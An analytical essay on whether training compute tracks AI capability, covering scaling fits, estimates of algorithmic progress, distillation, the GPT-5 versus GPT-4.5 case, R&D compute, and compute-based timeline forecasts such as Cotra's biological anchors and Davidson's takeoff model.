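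They then checked whether a curve fitted to one period still held in the next. It did on four of six benchmarks, where the share of new models under the curve was within 2 points of the intended 98%. In math, newer models kept scoring above the curve, so the compute needed for a given score was falling. However, most of the test periods were only three months long, and the data ended in March 2025. A curve that holds for a few quarters could still shift a lot over three years.

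Compute also predicted performance less well than the smooth curves suggest. On the researchers' main measure, the curve's error on new models was only about a fifth lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute. Before post-training, a larger model quite often scored below a smaller one, but the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. So compute is a better guide to what developers could get out of a model through post-training than to how any particular model performs right after pre-training.

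### Seeing the compute first

A company needs chips before it can train an AI model, and outsiders can track chip shipments. On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Broadcom's third-quarter shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it supplies to Google, were equivalent to 2 million H100s, twice the second-quarter figure. Many of those chips could hardly have been used to complete a training run by that date.

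Spending plans give an earlier indication of future compute than chip shipments do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. Plans can change, though, and neither chip shipments nor a company's total budget shows how much compute will go into one training run.

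Training compute is clearly a leading indicator of capability for the developer, which chooses the size of the run and can predict at least some of the model's scores from smaller runs. This is only partly true for everyone else, because compute can be a lagging indicator outside the company. The public estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute, for example, appeared in October 2026, a month after the model's release.

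### Compute against overall capability

Single benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty, so the broader evidence comes from measures that combine many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is here the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, a computer can find the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.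 The published index stretches this scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, Epoch AI explains.

Capability on this scale rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The method does not use compute or dates as inputs, so this relationship is not built into it.

The time horizon is easier to interpret. It is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and plotted it against models' release dates. An informal LessWrong post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, plotted it against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute instead and found that models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons about five times as long.

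The fit was fairly loose (R² = 0.73), and many of the newest models were missing because nobody had estimated their compute. With only OpenAI's GPT models, the fit was much closer and the gain fell to about 3.2 times, but there were just four data points. Task length also correlated better with release date than with compute, which surprised the post's author.

### The trouble with release dates

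The main weakness of all fits that predict capability from training compute is that newer models have usually had both more compute and better methods. Epoch AI notes that general capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. A fit that includes only compute will therefore attribute to compute the gains that came from other improvements.

A little algebra shows how large the error can be. Let Y be the time horizon, and suppose that

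log Y = β log C + m t

where β is the true effect of compute and m is the yearly gain from better methods. If compute grows steadily, so that log C = g t, then plotting log Y against log C gives a line with slope β + m/g. The extra m/g has nothing to do with the compute in the training run. And if all the models lie exactly on the trend, no amount of data will separate β from m/g, because every pair with the same sum fits equally well. The GPT-only fit has the same problem, since each new GPT model brought new methods as well as more compute.

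On GPQA, for example, Epoch AI lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with a score of 33% and training compute of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, scored 42% with about a twentieth of the compute. Reasoning models had a similar effect on the whole frontier. From September 2024, the highest ECI score rose by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. Someone who plotted the frontier against compute over those years would attribute part of that increase to bigger training runs.

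### Estimates that hold the methods or the date fixed

To get around the problem, researchers can compare models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way at about the same time. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) gives some support for this approach. It treats families of language models as differing only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability.

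Ho and colleagues estimated how capability rises with training compute within three generations of Meta's Llama models. On average, a tenfold increase in compute raised capability by 0.39 units, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Frontier capability was rising by 0.55 units a year. If compute grew fivefold a year, it would account for about 0.27 units of that, so crediting the whole rise to compute would overstate its effect by a factor of two. The estimate is rough, because each family had only four models and the slope for Llama 3.1 was much lower than for the other two.

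Whitfill and colleagues did the same for time horizons, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The slope was 0.454 on logarithmic scales, which means that ten times the compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The researchers adjusted the compute figures because Llama models of every size trained on the same text, which isn't the best use of more compute. They also inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. The line fitted well (R² = 0.949), with some sign that the gains were flattening at the highest levels of compute.

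Ho and colleagues also give a formula for converting capability into time horizon. We can apply it to their Llama slopes to compare them with the other estimates.

| Models compared | Source | Longer tasks per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| All with data | *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* | 5× |
| GPT models only | The same post | 3.2× |
| Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families | Whitfill and colleagues | 2.8× |
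| Three Llama families | Ho and colleagues, converted | 4.2× (2.8× to 5.5×) |

The converted figure may be too high because the conversion formula comes from models released at different times, which reintroduces some of the effect of newer methods. The gap between 5 and 2.8 compounds with each tenfold increase in compute, so a hundredfold increase would make the tasks that models can complete about 24 times as long on the steeper slope and 8 times as long on the flatter one. With the flatter slope and compute growing fivefold a year, time horizons would double about every 11 months, whereas METR measured a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025.

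*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) controls for date statistically, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compares the MMLU-Pro scores of models from the same developer or class of developer, allowing for differences between three release periods. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79 (standard error 0.19). A model that scored 50%, after correction for guessing, would be expected to score 69% with ten times the compute (95% range about 60 to 76%).

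So the effect of compute remains when the date is held roughly fixed. Methods could have improved within each period, since the periods were nine months to a year long, but finer controls for time gave similar results. The effect was smaller among the larger models from major developers, where the same tenfold increase in compute would raise a model's score from 50% to only 61%. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores.

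Mertens and colleagues also make the much stronger claim that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. That claim depends heavily on two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. For GPT-4.5 they used an outside guess of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 and four times the estimate for Astra. By their accounting, the extra compute should have raised the log-odds by 2.9. The actual rise was 2.5, even with better methods, so they conclude that GPT-4.5 used its compute unusually inefficiently. But the model would also look inefficient if the compute figure were too high. If the true figure were a tenth as large, compute's contribution would drop to about 2.1 and most of the apparent inefficiency would disappear.

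When they removed all the models whose compute came from that source, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier. They had also excluded ten reasoning models, and frontier progress depended less on scale when those models were included. Compute probably was the main driver of the best MMLU-Pro scores up to early 2025, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 80 to 90%.

### Whether better methods also depend on compute

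Estimates that hold methods fixed may understate the effect of compute, because developers also use a lot of it to find better methods. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their theory that the speed of algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, not on the number or skill of researchers. If so, halving the growth of R&D compute would slow both algorithmic progress and the growth of training runs, and would halve the growth of time horizons. The steeper slope would then be a fair guide to the future as long as companies expanded their experiments and final training runs at similar rates.

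The assumption is strong because, as the researchers acknowledge, it rules out the possibility that AI systems could speed up AI research by doing researchers' work. They also tried a version in which staff matter, and found that halving the growth of compute alone would still reduce the growth of time horizons by about 45%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR expects a milder effect. Limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but companies would make up part of the loss by investing more in algorithms.

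## Where compute and capability come apart

OpenAI used about as much compute to train gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, as it used for GPT-3 five years earlier. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but a comparison of training compute alone would miss this improvement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calculates from this gap that the compute needed for a given score fell two- to fivefold a year.

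### Effective compute

Researchers use the term "effective compute" for training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If developers now need only a third of the compute they needed in the reference year to reach some capability, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP. In practice, "algorithmic efficiency" includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

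Suppose training compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor a. Effective compute then grows by g × a, and the share of its logarithmic growth that comes from physical compute is

ln g / (ln g + ln a)

Algorithmic progress is hard to measure. An early attempt, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. But the result depends on the level of performance chosen, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out. Old methods can reach an easy target with some extra compute, so new methods look unimportant. For a hard target, old methods might need an impractical amount of compute, so new methods seem to account for nearly all the progress.

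### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

The best-known figure for language models, about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann's team and replaces the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D with "effective" values that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(p(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(q(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year, Y₀ is the reference year, and p and q are the rates of improvement. The fit used models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training. It also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, an assumption Epoch AI calls clearly false. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

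Using their combined capability scale, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about sixfold a year. They wrote a model's capability as k ln F + b, where F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods. Across the three Llama families, k averaged 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an annual reduction in compute by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9. The estimate depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 value alone would give a fourfold reduction, and the Llama 3.1 value a twentyfold reduction.

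MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the highest estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each score on a combined index of ten benchmarks, the paper tracks the smallest training run to reach that score over time and fits a line to the decline. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

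This is what the estimates imply if training compute itself grows fivefold a year:

| Source | Yearly efficiency gain | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share from physical compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 15× | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 30× | 47% |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 80× | 37% |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 300× | 28% |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up, or how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability level falls. Developers catching up can copy known methods and train on the output of stronger models. Ho and colleagues wanted to measure progress at the frontier, so they excluded models they knew had learned from stronger ones. Multiplying the growth of the largest training runs by a catch-up rate mixes the two kinds of progress, so the 28% and 37% probably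 understate how much compute contributes at the frontier.

The catch-up estimate is also very noisy. Across capability levels, the decline ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, distorted the result because their developers had supposedly used a great deal of compute to make up for poor methods. The author reran the analysis without them and got an average decline of 44-fold a year and a median of 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune new models to the tests, but forecast a fall of about 13-fold on the same measure for the following year.

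Other figures are mostly at the lower end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Epoch AI's newsletter gives its author's guess of tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At tenfold, physical compute would account for 41% of the growth.

The evidence is not enough to establish a single rate, but even the lowest central estimate is a serious problem for a fixed compute figure. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 10²⁴ in two years. If it falls sixtyfold a year, the same capability would take about 3 × 10²¹.

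### Gains that grow with the size of the run

All of these calculations treat efficiency as the same multiplier for small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without various innovations. Switching from the older long short-term memory network (LSTM) to a modern Transformer, with all the innovations they tested, cut the compute needed at the smallest scales by a factor of 7.9. Including published estimates for better data and other methods that they didn't test raised the total reduction to a factor of about 76. At the threefold rate, the reduction over the same period would be a factor of about 22,000.

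They found most of the missing gain in the slopes of the scaling curves. Suppose the avoidable loss falls as C^(−p) for an LSTM and as C^(−q) for a Transformer, with q larger than p. The factor by which the Transformer saves compute then grows as

C^(1 − p/q)

If the slopes were equal, the exponent would be zero and the saving would be the same at every scale. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the gain from all the innovations together was 3,360-fold. The Transformer and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and amount of training text accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other changes the researchers tested gave less than a twofold gain each.

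If this is right, a table that gives one share to compute and the rest to methods is misleading, because the Transformer helped little without large training runs, which would themselves have achieved far less without it. The measured rate of progress would also depend on the architecture used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, because the mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient as those.

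*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) finds the case against a uniform multiplier conclusive and offers an extreme alternative, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more unless T grows too. The paper also allows for another explanation, that researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because runs were getting larger. In that case, they might find other kinds of methods if compute stopped growing.

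"Conclusive" seems too strong to me, because the largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the 2023 figures extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for changing slopes in its historical data and found the effect negligible, but that data is a weak test because newer models also tended to be larger.

Better data is the main rival explanation. If training methods became ten times more efficient each year, they would have become about a million times more efficient between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later with a broadly similar design. Epoch AI finds it plausible that most of such a gain came from data, as developers moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text and spent billions of dollars on it. But Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older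 web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Still, gains that depend on larger training runs can't easily explain why models improved in 2025, when training compute grew little.

### Differences between companies

Two developers can get very different results from the same compute, even in the same year. Mertens and colleagues separated the effect of compute on MMLU-Pro scores from the effects of methods that everyone shares, methods particular to one company, and features unique to one model. Shared methods improved efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between the study's first and last periods, or about 3.5-fold a year. But the estimates for the second and third periods are almost the same, so nearly all of the gain came between the first and second, unlike the smooth curve that forecasters usually draw.

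The company effects were larger. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Among models from the same company, after allowing for release period, one at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

For comparison, training compute in their data differed by a factor of about 1,300 between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Compute can therefore separate a very large run from a very small one quite reliably. When two runs differ in compute by a factor of five, the developer's methods could easily matter more than that difference.

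### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Until late 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). They then learned to use much more reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before answering. Tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, although it required about a hundredth as much additional compute.

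Progress from scaling up post-training barely raises total training compute at first. If a model uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for post-training, a tenfold increase in post-training raises the total from 101 to 110, a change far too small to detect in public estimates that may be off by a factor of three. The next tenfold increase raises the total to 200, and further growth is hard to miss after that. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, so this growth might go undetected for less than a year. The same problem would recur whenever developers found another stage of training that used little compute and could be expanded.

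Reasoning models also use more inference compute, which the training figure doesn't include. On the index that MIRI used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 when it reasoned before answering and 41 when it didn't. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes particularly large gains from such reasoning in mathematics, software engineering and science, and says that more compute in the initial training still improves models.

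Some apparent gains in efficiency therefore come from shifting compute from training to use. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, but it was more expensive to run because it wrote much longer answers.

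The post's author doesn't think running costs matter much for catastrophic risk, since inference is cheap compared with what many attackers can spend. In one study, language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. The critic replied that running costs do matter for economically useful work. Both points seem right to me. A high running cost may delay AI's effect on GDP without doing much to stop a determined attacker.

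### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation makes a small model's training compute a poor guide to its capability. Epoch AI reports that an early example, DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Microsoft's Phi models relied heavily on synthetic data, which may partly explain why Microsoft looks so efficient in the estimates by Mertens and colleagues.

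Researchers disagree about whether estimates of efficiency should include distilled models. Ho and colleagues excluded them because some of the compute behind them is missing from the count. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* includes them, on the grounds that developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. Including them is reasonable for estimating how soon a capability will spread, but less useful for predicting when it will first appear, because distillation requires a stronger model to learn from. Excluding them is also hard, since developers often don't say which models are distilled.

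Distillation therefore mostly breaks the link between compute and capability below the frontier. The largest training runs can still roughly indicate what the best models will be able to do, but small runs are little help in predicting who else will soon have the same abilities.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the clearest exception at the frontier. OpenAI released it in August 2025, about six months after GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. It was still the better model, scoring 2.65 at its high reasoning setting on the scale that Ho and colleagues built, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5.

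OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but both can be roughly estimated. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization, that comes to between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a middle value of about 2.6 × 10²⁶. The middle value is about a fifteenth of the figure Mertens and colleagues used for GPT-4.5, which is another reason to doubt their claim that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about a fifth of Grok 4's compute, or roughly 10²⁶ FLOP.

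GPT-4.5 therefore used about 2.6 times as much compute, and OpenAI's methods had to become 2.6 times as efficient just for GPT-5 to match it. GPT-5 also scored 0.56 higher. With the formula from Ho and colleagues, the full gain is

(F₄.₅ / F₅) × e^(0.56/k)

where F₄.₅ and F₅ are the two models' training compute. With k at 0.168, the second factor is 28 and the full gain is about 73-fold. The result changes a lot with the inputs:

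| Slope k | GPT-4.5 used 1.2× the compute | 2.6× | 5.6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (Llama 2) | 20 | 43 | 92 |
| 0.168 (average) | 34 | 73 | 160 |
| 0.12 (Llama 3.1) | 130 | 280 | 600 |

Even the smallest number in the table is far above the ordinary trend. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, it would have slightly more than doubled between the two releases. If it grew sixtyfold a year, it would have risen about six- to eightfold.

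Reasoning accounts for much of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that new post-training techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Better data and everything else would then account for the remaining factor of about seven in the 73-fold gain. But GPT-4.5 wasn't a reasoning model, so part of the gain comes from the inference compute that OpenAI uses each time GPT-5 answers a question. OpenAI may also have used larger models to write some of GPT-5's training data. If GPT-4.5 was one of them, counting its training compute toward GPT-5's would put GPT-5's total above GPT-4.5's.

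The widespread disappointment with GPT-4.5 doesn't show that extra compute had stopped improving models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models to predict how well a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute should perform, and GPT-4.5 roughly matched or beat that prediction. But OpenAI had found a less expensive way to improve its models. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI would have needed more time, experiments and data to apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and that competition left it little time.

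In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training runs for its next flagship. If the estimate of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra is about right, OpenAI did return to them. Training compute stopped tracking capability for only one generation of models, but that was long enough to mislead a forecaster in 2025.

### The compute that goes into experiments

GPT-5's smaller final training run doesn't prove that compute no longer matters. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most R&D compute is used outside final runs, including for the experiments that help companies find methods like those behind GPT-5.

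Such experiments can't all be small. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", Epoch AI reports. Other ideas can look bad at small scale but work at large scale. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, a company short of compute would have trouble even recognizing the most valuable methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, describes experiments as a way to be sure of the algorithm before committing to a large run, Transformer reports.

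This supports using compute in general as an indicator, but it weakens the case for training compute specifically. In 2025, OpenAI's R&D compute and the training compute of its flagship model moved in opposite directions, and capability moved with R&D compute. R&D compute is probably the better guide to the capability of a leading company's next model. Training compute is still useful for comparing models built using the same methods.

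R&D compute is measured for a whole company, so it can't show which model will be the capable one. Public figures exist for only a few companies, too few to fit a curve like those for training compute. Broader spending figures are easier to find, but they are harder to interpret because a company's total compute bill also rises when more customers use its models. For example, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

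R&D compute is also a weak indicator of capability at companies that are catching up. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, with less training compute, and Epoch AI suggests that distillation may have helped. A follower can benefit from another company's experiments, but the compute used for them counts toward the other company's R&D compute.

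## Forecasting dates from training compute

A forecaster can turn a compute trend into a date by estimating how much compute transformative AI would need and projecting when developers will be able to afford that much. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked Cotra, a senior researcher there, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. She released a draft of more than 200 pages in 2020 and warned in the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that her numbers were still "very much in flux".

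Cotra asked when one project could afford to train a single model that would be transformative when run in many copies. This is a narrower question than when transformative AI would arrive. Epoch AI describes her answer as a "soft upper bound", because training one giant model is a brute-force approach and someone might find a cheaper method first.

### How much compute transformative AI might need

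Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation it took to produce one. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each computing on average about as much as a nematode worm.

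The other four anchors start from the brain's processing speed. They use the "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. For text, that is three or four words. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would do about as much arithmetic per subjective second as a brain does, so that

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

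Scaling laws give the number of data points for a given number of parameters. The genome anchor assumes the model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The three neural network anchors assume the number that would be typical of a neural network running at the brain's speed.

The middle term is the effective horizon length, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. A second may be enough for predicting the next word, but it could take months to learn whether a decision about running a company was good. Cotra considered this the largest source of uncertainty, with values ranging from one subjective second to a billion.

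| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 15% | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 30% |
| Medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 60% |
| Long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |
| More than any anchor | – | 10% | 100% |

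The weights are Cotra's judgments. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. The anchor also implied a substantial chance that the compute used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft, would have been enough for transformative AI.

Each anchor is a wide probability distribution around its median. If wᵢ is an anchor's weight and Fᵢ(E) is the probability, under that anchor, that E effective FLOP would be enough, the chance that someone can afford a transformative model by year t is

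P(t) = Σ wᵢ × Fᵢ(E(t))

where E(t) is the effective compute that the best-funded project can afford in that year.

### What a developer could afford

Affordable effective compute is the product of spending on the largest run, FLOP per dollar and efficiency relative to 2020. Cotra assumed a $1 billion run in 2025, with spending then doubling about every two years. She capped spending at 1% of the largest national economy's GDP, based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Once spending reached the cap, it could grow only as fast as GDP, about 3% a year.

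Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold improvement. She also assumed that better methods would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, with a limit on the total reduction that differed between anchors. The full model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her own median was 2050.

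### A worked example

A simplified version needs only one requirement, say the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Suppose a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and methods are four times as efficient as in 2020, after two halvings of the requirement. A $1 billion run then provides

10⁹ × (4 × 10¹⁷) × 4 = 1.6 × 10²⁷ effective FLOP

This is about 19 million times too little. Spending doubles every two years, and hardware and methods each become twice as efficient every 2.5 years. Effective compute therefore doubles 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3 times a year, which means it grows about 2.5-fold. If US GDP is $24 trillion in 2025 (in 2020 dollars), spending reaches its cap of 1% of GDP in 2042, when effective compute is about 9 × 10³³ FLOP. Growth then slows to about 1.8-fold a year, and effective compute reaches the requirement in 2044. Effective compute grows more slowly in Cotra's full model, partly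 because spending growth tapers off before the cap and methods improve more slowly for some anchors.

Dividing the requirement by 1,000 makes the date only eight years earlier, 2036, while multiplying it by 1,000 makes the date twelve years later, 2056, because by then the budget is growing only as fast as GDP. For comparison, moving from one horizon category to the next changes the median requirement by a factor of about 300.

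This calculation uses GDP only to cap the budget, and GDP's growth rate has little effect on the date. Assuming US growth of 2% a year instead of 3% moves the date by about four months. The size of the cap matters more, but lowering it from 1% of GDP to 0.1% delays the date by only four years.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy also estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. At the 20% threshold, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world GDP if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

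Davidson's best guess is that the end point requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as the start, though he considers anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. Closing that gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years if human investment alone raised effective compute by half an order of magnitude a year. A more careful treatment of bottlenecks lengthens this to about 12 years. Letting AI automate part of the research and the wider economy shortens it to about five. GDP is part of that feedback, because automation raises output and a larger economy can spend more on training.

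When Davidson ran his model many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, the median transition took about three years, with an 80% range of roughly 0.8 to 12.5 years. His median date for full automation of cognitive work was 2043, ten years earlier than the equivalent date from Cotra's model. He used the same distribution of compute requirements as Cotra, but allowed for more spending and for AI speeding up its own development.

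The model leaves out delays between developing AI and deploying it, and it doesn't treat data as a separate input. It also can't predict when an AI system would reach milestones such as becoming superhuman at deception. Davidson thinks these milestones may be correlated with those his model can date, but a predicted date for full automation is not a prediction of when AI would become dangerous.

### Yudkowsky's objection

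Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought the whole method was flawed. He argued that evolution and the brain use computation very differently from an AI system, so we can infer little from their totals about what AI would require. He also expected a new paradigm that nobody could represent as a gain in efficiency. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares such a shift to the airplane, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900.

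Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the specific weaknesses people have pointed out, but still finds the method useful for setting bounds. The worked example gives this some support, since even the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP becomes affordable around 2070 if methods keep improving at the same rate. Someone who thinks transformative AI is centuries away would therefore have to reject more than the choice of anchor. But the method provides no comparable lower bound, because a better approach could need far less compute than any anchor.

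A reviewer of *Draft report on AI timelines* compares Cotra's framework to a climate model and argues that it assumes very little. For example, someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can enter a higher compute requirement. This flexibility makes the framework good for locating disagreements but also hard to refute, since a forecaster can always explain a missed date by raising the requirement.

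The lifetime anchor has been partly tested. The largest known run of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If methods had improved threefold a year since 2020, that was about 1.2 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP, twelve times the lifetime anchor's median, but the resulting model didn't transform the world. By the same calculation, GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, is still far below the short-horizon median. With sixfold improvement a year, it would be at about half that median. So even this test depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress.

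### How the 2020 inputs turned out

The choice of biological anchor affected the forecast less than critics and defenders expected. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. He cites METR's time horizons as evidence about which anchor is right, but those measure the length of tasks that models can complete. Cotra's horizon is about how much experience a model needs for training, so the two could differ a lot.

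The larger error was in algorithmic progress. Using John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, Alexander finds that Cotra was fairly close on spending growth and hardware prices. But she expected methods to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's estimate is 200%, which means tripling each year. Cotra had relied mainly on the study of how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an easy target by later standards. She then lowered its rate of progress because she expected narrow benchmarks to improve faster than the ability to train a transformative model. She had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

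Correcting that one input in the worked example moves the date from 2044 to 2032. The last column also uses the observed record for 2025 and compute growth of 3.6-fold a year, the rate in Crox's comparison. It keeps the 1% cap and assumes FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.1 years.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Original inputs | Methods improve threefold a year | Compute growth also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
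| 3 × 10³¹ | 2036 | 2028 | 2027 |
| 3 × 10³⁴ | 2044 | 2032 | 2030 |
| 3 × 10³⁷ | 2056 | 2036 | 2034 |

Crox got a similar result, 2030, when he put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model. Faster growth also makes the compute requirement matter less. A millionfold difference in the requirement now moves the date by only seven years, instead of twenty. That weakens Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors, but it makes the forecast depend even more on whether growth continues.

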